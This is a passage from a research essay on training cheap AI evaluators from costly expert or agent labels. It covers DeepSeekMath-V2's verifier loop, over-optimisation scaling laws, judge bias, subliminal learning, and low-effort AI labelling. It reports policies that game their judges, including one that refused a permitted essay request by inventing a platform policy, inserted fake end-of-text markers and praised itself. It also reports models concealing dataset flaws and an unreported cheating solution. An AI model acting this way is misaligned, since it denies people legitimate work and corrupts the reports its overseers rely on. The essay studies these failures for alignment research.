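The closest published version of the loop for evaluators comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of mathematical proofs and used it to train a model that writes proofs. They then used extra verification to label the new proofs as training data for the next verifier. Wu and colleagues also retrained their verifier over several rounds, but experts supplied the labels each time.

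The first labels came from people. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model write and revise solutions. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and then predict its score. If s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward was

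1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as the analysis followed the required format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0 therefore earned half the reward.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it describes a flaw that does not exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade a set of the verifier's analyses, and trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It judges whether the faults in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero.

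On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned both those grades and the training rewards, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly.

Next, the researchers trained a proof writer on the verifier's scores. When they asked this model to write a proof and grade it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They changed the reward to

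R = 0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

The second term is high only if the model predicts the verifier's score and the meta-verifier approves of its reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof can still get a total of 0.24 by rating it worthless, but gets 0 if it rates the proof perfect. If the proof is worth 0.5, an accurate assessment can bring the total to 0.62, while rating it perfect brings the total to at most 0.50.

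Each round trained the verifier first and then trained the proof writer from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that could both check and write proofs.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the proof writer improved, it produced proofs whose errors the verifier could miss in a single reading. These proofs were the most useful for further training, but they took people a long time to check. To help the mathematicians, Shao and colleagues had the verifier write several analyses of each proof. They noticed that more analyses made it more likely that at least one would find a real fault, and that confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one. They then automated the whole procedure.

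1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5), the model makes m separate checks of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
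5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

Shao and colleagues do not give the values of n, m and k. Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2, and a proof gets a perfect score in five analyses, 0.5 in one and 0 in two. If at least three of the five checks confirm each of the two analyses that gave it 0, the proof's final score is 0, even though most of the analyses found nothing wrong. If the checks confirm only one of the two, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

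This rule can catch flaws that a majority vote would miss. Suppose each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the checks are always correct. The table shows what happens to a proof with that flaw when k is 2.

| Analyses per proof | Labelled as flawed | Set aside | Wrongly labelled perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| 32 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A majority vote would almost always pass the proof in both cases. But if the verifier can't detect the flaw, the rule gives the proof a score of 1 however many analyses the verifier writes. Because the analyses and checks come from the same model, they probably share more errors than they do in this example.

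In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement. They also do not compare the verifier before and after those two rounds, so their results do not show how much the repetition added.

### Competition results and later tests

The finished model did very well in competitions, using a great deal of computation on each problem. It started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs.

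| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad results reached gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. Shao and colleagues also report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. For the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results are good evidence that the verifier was useful on competition problems. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a separate comparison on 91 easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because the model's own verifier did the grading.

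Others have since reused parts of the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same search to a smaller model. It also shows how much an automatic grader can differ from human graders. On the harder half of a set of olympiad-style problems, averaging 64 automatic grades gave DeepSeekMath-V2 a score of 73.8%, 11.9 points above the human rating. A different rule for combining the grades gave 57.7%, 4.2 points below the human rating.

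*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted the search and the rewards for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, dropping the reward for self-assessment. Three versions of the model wrote proofs. Two of those versions each verified every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were perfect. At the 2026 IMO, it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of Problems 3 and 6.

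During the contest, the system's own verifier estimated its score at about 32. Afterwards, a separate jury of models graded the proofs and also arrived at about 32. Both totals were only about two points too high, but both graders had given too much credit on the same problems, 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect a "shared blind spot" rather than random variation. A laboratory that trained its next verifier on either set of verdicts would risk teaching that verifier the same mistake.

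The researchers let the search continue after the contest. After more than eight hours, it found a new solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially graded 4 out of 7. The verifier had not accepted this proof but had rated it above the one the system submitted, so it could still detect an improvement on a problem where it had overrated the earlier proof.

Tests of other verifiers suggest that invented or mistaken reasons remain common. Kong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the 11 models they tested, rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs for the right reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but correctly explained the fault in only 32.0% of invalid ones. A loop that checks only verdicts would carry many correct verdicts with wrong reasons into the next round.

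Changing the verification method may help where more samples do not. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared an agent that checks proofs step by step with simpler ways of prompting a model, using 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. The simpler methods missed the planted false statements, and their results varied only slightly over three trials, which suggests a systematic weakness. The agent found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The sample is small, but it supports giving the costly team a different procedure from the evaluator's instead of just more readings.

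### A simple model of error over rounds

A short formula illustrates how the loop could improve an evaluator and why the improvement might stop. It is an illustration and does not come from measurements:

new error = a × old error + b.

Here a is the share of the old evaluator's errors the team leaves uncorrected, and b is the amount training adds to the error rate when the new evaluator imitates the team. Suppose the first evaluator is wrong on 20% of reports, a is 0.5 and b is 0.02. The error rate falls to 12% after one round, then to 8%, 6% and 5%, and settles at 4%. At that point the team's corrections remove two percentage points in each round and training adds two back. An evaluator that started at 2% would get worse until it also reached 4%.

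If a is less than 1, the error settles at b / (1 − a).

| Share left uncorrected (a) | Error added by training (b) | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.02 | No limit: two points more each round |

In practice, *a* differs between kinds of error. In the example with eight analyses per proof, a single reading misses the flaw 80% of the time and about 25% of labeled proofs get the wrong label, so *a* is about 0.3 for that flaw. For a flaw that no analysis can detect, *a* is 1.

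Suppose 5 of the 20 percentage points of initial error come from flaws that neither the team nor the evaluator can detect. If a and b keep the same values for the rest, the error settles at 9%, because the 5 undetectable points remain. A laboratory that tests its evaluator only against the team's labels would measure an error of about 2%, the part that training adds. It would need planted errors, experts or later outcomes to discover the other 7 points.

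Several things could make b grow from one round to the next:

- The policy starts to write reports unlike those in the training set, so the evaluator has to judge unfamiliar material.
- The team relies more on experiments and code whose results the student never sees.
- The labelling rule discards the most difficult items. In the example with eight analyses, it sets aside a third of the proofs with the subtle flaw, and the next evaluator sees fewer of them.
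- The laboratory buys fewer labels per round because each investigation costs more, which leaves the evaluator with more random error.

A policy that trains against the evaluator can also learn to exploit its mistakes, which is the subject of the next section.

### Imitating ever longer work

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has described a version of the loop for research that nobody knows how to grade. Critics had objected that an AI system trained on people's verdicts would learn to repeat their mistaken opinions. Clymer suggested starting with AI systems that faithfully imitate an excellent researcher working for a short period, such as three months. Many copies working together would produce what that researcher might produce in six months, and developers would train a new imitator on the result. Copies of the new imitator would help build a 12-month imitator, then a 24-month one,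 until the imitators could do the equivalent of decades of work.

Clymer argues that each step requires only a small leap beyond the previous one. He expects the imitators to be good judges of their successors. He bets that ten copies, each given three months, could tell whether another system's work was as good as six months of the researcher's. Errors might still build up from step to step, so he suggests using a varied group of imitators that fail in different ways and can correct one another. This variety is meant to keep the value of a in the formula low. The scheme assumes that the AI systems are not secretly pursuing other aims.

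One reader replied that the scheme could not work in general, because some problems have to be solved in sequence. Ten people with three months each cannot always do the work of one person who has more time. If the copies work one after another, each can pass on only a limited summary of what it has understood. The reader cited the poor results of Ought's relay experiment with programmers.

Clymer conceded the scheme was probably far from the best, and said he meant it to show how good behaviour could survive many handovers. He expects developers instead to train AI systems mostly on tasks that a program can grade, with a little training on hard-to-check tasks at the end. The AI systems would then build their successors in much the same way and eventually find better methods.

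The reader asked why success on tasks that a program can grade should carry over to judging research that nobody can grade. Clymer answers that developers can train a model to imitate how careful people change their minds. Graders would need to recognise whether the model responded sensibly to new evidence, but they would not need to know the right answer to the research question. A model that kept responding sensibly would move towards better answers than the graders' own.

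Another critic objected that a model could also learn to produce reasoning that only looks careful, and that telling the difference takes time and expertise. The critic also doubted that training on long tasks would generalise well from a small amount of data. Long tasks are hard to learn without frequent feedback, which the critic believed most recent progress had depended on. A six-month research project might provide only one grade at the end.

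Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, agrees that developers would have to test whether the approach works. They could train a model without data from after 2020, then check whether it forecasts better than people and discovers the key results of later research. Success would be strong evidence that the approach works for forecasting and empirical research, but weaker evidence that it works for philosophy or alignment strategy. DeepSeekMath-V2 does not settle the dispute either, because mathematicians could still check the automatic labels used in its last rounds of training.

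In the Redwood Research post on deference, Greenblatt similarly hopes that AI systems that start out good enough will make their successors better aligned and wiser. He calls the range of good enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how the process would work and how hard it would be to get into that range.

In the formula above, the starting error does not affect where the error settles, but it would if worse evaluators also made the team worse at correcting errors. Suppose a is five times the old error and b is 0.01. An evaluator that starts with an error of 15% improves to about 12%, then 9%, and settles near 1%. One that starts at 25% gets worse, reaching 32% after one round and 53% after two. The dividing line is at about 19%, so a laboratory in this position would need an independent estimate of its first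 evaluator's error before starting the loop.

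## When a model is trained against the cheap evaluator

A policy rewarded for high scores will write more of whatever the cheap evaluator overrates, such as the long limitations sections in the earlier example, and less of what it underrates. As a result, more and more of the evaluator's errors are undeserved high scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation once true quality falls while the score is still rising.

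### How 95% agreement can hide a flaw

Suppose the laboratory tests a pass-or-fail evaluator on 1,000 reports, and it agrees with the team on 950. Ten of the reports falsely claim that another group has reproduced the main result. The team searches for the replication, finds none and fails all ten. The evaluator cannot search, and it passes all ten. On the other 990 reports, the team and the evaluator each pass 40%, but the evaluator wrongly passes 20 and wrongly fails 20.

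The laboratory then trains a policy that starts by writing the same mix of reports. Assume for simplicity that each round of training reweights the kinds of report in proportion to how often they pass, and that the policy learns nothing else. Reports with the false claim always pass and the others pass 40% of the time, so the ratio of reports with the claim to reports without it grows 2.5-fold per round.

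| Rounds of training | Reports with the false claim | Evaluator passes | Team would pass | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 20% | 48% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 0.4% | 1% |

The evaluator has not changed and would still agree with the team on 95% of the original 1,000 reports. Real training would improve the honest reports too, but inventing a replication is much easier than doing better research.

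### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 family. To avoid paying people for labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against each small model and tracked the large model's score.

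They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method had moved from the original policy, they used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is its square root, the true score R followed

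best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the evaluator's errors lower it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at d = 0. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

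Training against larger evaluators led to higher peak quality and a smaller β. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, though its quality peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the policy for moving away from that point had the same effect as stopping early.

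Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training set. For example, an evaluator may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get long enough. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the cheap evaluator's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed, any gain in the score divides between them in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of the gain would be real, and quality would never fall.

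Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the highest reachable quality depends on the number of labels. They trained evaluators on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain in true quality grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under exact proportionality, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the peak gain by only 41%. In their theory, letting the KL divergence grow beyond roughly log M adds risk without adding quality. A few thousand costly labels could therefore bring much of the benefit of a huge set, but only if the laboratory stops optimizing early. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of existing answers, not a trained policy.

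### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the true standard for scoring answers to general requests. They trained Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning, and then trained three small policies on the judges' scores.

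Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from that judge while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, got very high scores from both its reasoning judge and gpt-oss-120b.

The trained model had learned to deceive the judges. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade essays. It then marked its response as finished, added a note praising the refusal and made up a policy banning exactly that request. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred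 the trained model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

One of their judges closely matches the 95% example. It compared two answers at a time and agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of test pairs. The policy trained against it learned to insert fake end-of-text markers, invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and praise itself.

Agreement on a test set also did not predict which judges would stay reliable longer when policies were trained against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read a rubric but did not reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.897 and 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for policies trained against the rubric judge and rose for those trained against the reasoning judge. Reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's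 reasoning failed in the same way as judges without reasoning.

The standard in this experiment was a single model reading each answer once. A team of agents would probably notice if it received a refusal instead of a research report, and so would anyone who read a few outputs. But a laboratory that only compared the cheap evaluator's scores with gpt-oss-120b's would have seen both rise and kept training.

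These policies found the trick by trial and error, but a more capable system might study its grader deliberately. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security test seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can only learn to exploit a flaw if it sometimes produces the outputs that the evaluator overrates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in one number:

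exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

Some judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The researchers first fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 such patterns at known rates. If 2% of its answers follow a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, then 1.2% of all its answers earn an undeserved reward. This share is called the exposure, and here it amounts to about three of the 256 answers in each training step.

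A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6 of those 12 runs. A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a verifier that wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start of training led to worse results than one that wrongly accepted more.

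Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems. Their training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. On a hard problem most of the others fail, so a fake answer that is accepted stands out. Such an answer pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem. This is a bad sign for hard-to-check tasks, where honest success may also be rare. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the winning pattern. Another pattern took over in both, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

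All of this comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters. It produced the patterns too rarely to exploit them until the researchers planted them. A laboratory could still use the idea by sampling reports from its policy before training and sending the highest-scoring ones to the team. If several scored too high for the same reason, the policy is likely to exploit that flaw.

### Why crediting a failure does more harm

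When the evaluator passes a bad report, the policy is rewarded for it and writes more reports like it, so false passes become more common. False fails become rarer, because the policy writes fewer of the good reports that the evaluator wrongly fails. The policy loses some useful feedback this way, but it can still earn rewards with other good reports.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, call the first kind of mistake over-crediting. They had a language model judge transcripts of customer-service agents, and they used a database check to determine whether each agent had completed its task. In one case, the booking tool returned an error because the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. A judge with a general rubric passed the transcript.

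To make the judge stricter, the researchers showed a model the cases the judge had got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and had it revise the rubric. On 62 new transcripts, the general rubric passed 9 of the 52 failures and the revised one passed 6. Both wrongly failed 8 of the 10 successes. The paper describes the reduction in false passes as about half, but it is a third and is based on a difference of three transcripts.

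Even with the revised rubric, six of the eight transcripts that the judge passed were failures. If a laboratory rewarded a policy for those passes, three quarters of the rewards would go to failed work. The judge passed only 11.5% of the failures, but there were five times as many failures as successes. Quinn and colleagues argue that passing failed work can select bad policies, while failing successful work only requires a retry, but they did not train a policy in their experiments.

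Other work suggests that the two kinds of mistake can do equal harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives that if errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the useful part of the training signal shrinks by the factor

1 − (false-pass rate) − (false-fail rate).

A false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 30% leave 60% of the signal, as do the same rates swapped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers added errors to the grading of programming tasks. The policy's best test score was 0.878 with 50% false passes and 5% false fails, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. The researchers do not think such differences show that one kind of error is generally preferable.

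These results are about errors that no particular behaviour can trigger, but the invented replication gets a false pass every time, so the policy can learn to invent replications. False fails can be systematic too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, which deprives the policy of earned rewards. If an evaluator rejected nearly all good reports, the policy would have little to learn from.

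A laboratory could also trust the evaluator's rejections more than its passes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes treating passes as unlabelled. In one test, a language model checked solutions to olympiad problems. Its rejections were almost always right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions, so a pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct.

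### Refreshing the labels during training

The main remedy is to keep buying costly labels as the policy changes.

1. Train the policy against the cheap evaluator for a fixed number of steps and save a copy.
2. Have the team evaluate a sample of the policy's newest reports.
3. If the evaluator's scores and the team's verdicts have both improved, continue training.
4. If the evaluator's scores have risen but the team's verdicts have not, stop and go back to the last good copy.
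5. Have the team label more of the new reports, including some with the highest scores.
6. Retrain the evaluator on the old and new labels, test it on new reports that it has not seen, and resume training.

A small sample can miss the early signs. In the replication example, the share of reports that the team would pass falls by only two percentage points in the first two rounds, too small a drop to detect reliably with 100 verdicts. But among reports that the evaluator passes, the share that the team would fail rises from 7% to 18%. The laboratory will notice the problem sooner if it spends part of its budget checking reports that the evaluator passes.

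Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing. If the policy moves a total distance d and the laboratory retrains the evaluator at k equal intervals, the final true score rises by βd log k. Four intervals would add 1.39βd and eight would add 2.08βd, so each doubling adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay constant. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each round of new labels, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original weights each time was the most robust method, but it limited how much the policy could improve.

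### An experiment with scarce expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this remedy on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for proposed alignment research projects. A stronger model stood in for a human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each item and then a score out of 100. The cheap evaluator was a copy of the policy's own model.

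The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement the cheaper methods recovered, and what fraction of the expert judgements they needed.

| Cheap evaluator | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
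| Rubric written from expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the judgements | About 35%, with 1/30 |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

When Ye and Benton used rubrics, they checked for over-optimisation every 50 steps and updated the evaluator when the expert's scores fell. Later updates helped little. Fine-tuning the evaluator worked much better. With that method, they refreshed the labels at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps. The smallest version for stories started with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 per round.

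The written critiques were important. An evaluator trained only on the scores broke down within 200 steps in every round, even though it had as many judgements as the largest version. Fresh labels also seem to have helped. When the researchers restarted the story policy from its original weights, it recovered the full improvement with the evaluators from the second and third rounds but not with the first, which had seen only the original policy's stories. The later evaluators had also seen more stories in total, so freshness may not explain the whole difference. For writing rubrics, picking stories on which the evaluator was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert worked no better than picking them at random. Each result comes from only one or two training runs.

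A laboratory that used teams of agents as the expert would pay more. At the $2,000 per label assumed earlier, the smallest version would cost $6 million to start and $3 million per round. The laboratory could buy this labour at any time without recruiting people, but finishing 1,500 evaluations in a day would take 75,000 agents.

In Ye and Benton's experiment, the expert and the evaluator read the same text. But a team would also fail reports for faults in code that the evaluator never sees. Training would then favour reports with convincing text and faulty code, and the team would keep finding the same problem after every refresh.

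### Uses that put less pressure on the evaluator

The same evaluator can be useful even when it isn't used to train a policy. Suppose the laboratory uses the evaluator from the replication example to filter its 1,000 reports and keeps the 406 that pass. The share of sound reports rises from 40% to 93%, while the share with the false claim rises only from 1% to 2.5%. But if the laboratory trains a policy on the filtered reports, has the policy write new ones, and filters again, the false claims will build up as they did in the table.

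Ranking a few candidates is also fairly safe. If the evaluator gives numerical scores and always scores reports with the false claim highest, the top-scoring report contains the claim about 4% of the time with four candidates and 63% of the time with 100. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between the cheap evaluator's scores and the true scores under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, so choosing among existing answers is not safe in itself. Choosing among only a few is safer because it optimises less.

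Monitoring puts no optimisation pressure on the model if the laboratory only reads the results. For example, the evaluator could score a random sample of finished reports each week and send the lowest-scoring ones to the team. Its error rate would stay close to its error rate on the test set as long as the reports stayed similar to those in the test set. But if developers kept changing the model until the low scores stopped, they would be optimising it against the evaluator themselves, though more slowly than automated training would.

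## Labelling AIs with shared faults or aims of their own

A cheap evaluator can give bad grades even if no policy ever trains against it, because it learns the faults in its teacher's verdicts. If the 50 agents are copies of one model, they share its tastes, its work habits and any hidden aims it has. There is good evidence that a model's tastes affect its verdicts, some evidence that models put too little effort into hard-to-check tasks, and hardly any evidence that models mislabel data on purpose.

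### Judges that favour their own students

Language models often rate their own writing above that of other models, which researchers call self-preference. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge can also favour models trained on its writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Pairs of these students then answered the same questions, and their teachers judged whose answers were better.

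For two teachers i and j, let W(i, i) be the share of comparisons that i's student wins when i is the judge, and W(i, j) the share it wins when j is the judge. The advantage of having its own teacher as the judge is

(W(i, i) − A) / A, where A is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j).

The preference leakage score is the average of this figure and the same figure for j's student. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is 20%. The table shows scores averaged over two sets of questions.

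| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly. The measure only compares two judges with each other, so it would also be near zero if both had the same tastes.

The bias grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was strongest on subjective questions. The smallest students benefited most from it, perhaps because small models mainly learn surface features such as formatting. Li and colleagues also expect bias when the judge and the teacher are different models in the same family, or when one descends from the other.

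A laboratory would have this problem if it trained its policy partly on reports that the labelling model had written. The team would overrate the policy's reports for their familiar style. The cheap evaluator could easily learn the same preference, because style, unlike a fault in the code, is visible in the text. Li and colleagues did not train an evaluator on their judges' verdicts, so this last step is an inference. But How2Judge repeated most of its teacher's mistakes, which suggests that evaluators learn such biases.

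### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. For example, they told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second copy of the model on the lists, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the second copy then named cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect seems to depend on the two models starting from the same or similar weights. One hypothesis is that making certain numbers more likely also makes certain unrelated words more likely, because the same weights produce both.

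The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appeared when the researchers trained a small add-on to the model's weights, a common way to save computation, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Training raised the share of one model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the model had seen during training.

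A few researchers have tested whether an AI judge's traits can pass to another model through its verdicts. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt. They told a second copy, the judge, that it loved a certain animal, and measured how much this raised the probability it gave each list. They labelled the list with the largest increase as better and the one with the smallest as worse. They then trained one neutral model on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The first model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 96% of test questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, where chance would give about 50%.

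Costly labels are written verdicts, though, and the effect was much less reliable when the judge had to write down which list it preferred. The three figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the labels tended to push the models in the wrong direction. When the judge had been trained to love the animal, the figures were 84% for lions, 2% for cats and 62% for pandas.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores as the reward for two small models that wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each score was again the probability that the judge gave to the list. The model's preference moved towards the judge's favourite animal in 17 of 48 settings. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, which helps explain how a preference can enter a score. But the changes were small, and the models'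 actual answers shifted in only two settings, which could be chance. Judges told to value harshness or rudeness also moved one of the models in that direction, changing its implied choices by up to one percentage point.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used numerical labels for an unrelated task, which are more like stored scores. A teacher model with a strong visual preference produced the labels, and a student that started from the same base model acquired part of the preference. Magistrali and colleagues used up to 30,000 labelled pairs per model. Training on more examples may have moved the student further towards the teacher, so a set of 1,000 costly labels might transmit less.

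None of these experiments trained an evaluator on a team's verdicts about research. If the risk is real, a laboratory can probably reduce it by building the cheap evaluator from a different model family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting when the judge came from the other family, though they do not claim to have ruled it out.

### Low effort that looks like success

In a Redwood Research post on misaligned behaviour, Greenblatt describes models as barely trying on conceptual and writing tasks, the kind of work that costly evaluation is meant for. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Several of his examples involve work that a labelling team would also have to do.

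He had AI agents build a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions in the first version gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample without mentioning any problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. In another case, a model had to compare and merge several agents' solutions to a task with a numerical score. One solution had got its high score by blatant cheating, but the model did not report this until he asked.

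Using more AI labour may make this worse. Greenblatt saw more cheating when he used more labour on a task, including when several attempts competed and a reviewer picked the best. This may be partly because large tasks are more tempting to cheat on, but he doubts that is the whole explanation. An attempt that cheats and oversells its results can look better than an honest one, so picking the best-looking attempt may favour cheating. He also found that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project if its agents had run their own reviews during the work. A team of 50 agents that check one another's work might have the same problem.

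A lazy team could skim a philosophical report, write a long list of checks it hadn't made and give the report a respectable score. The laboratory would then be paying $2,000 for a label no better than a quick judge's.

Low effort can also produce false alarms. One reader of Greenblatt's post, who runs a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, said that when models found no real flaw in a program, they reported non-issues, such as a web page loading a script from Google Analytics. A team instructed to find faults might mark down sound reports in the same way.

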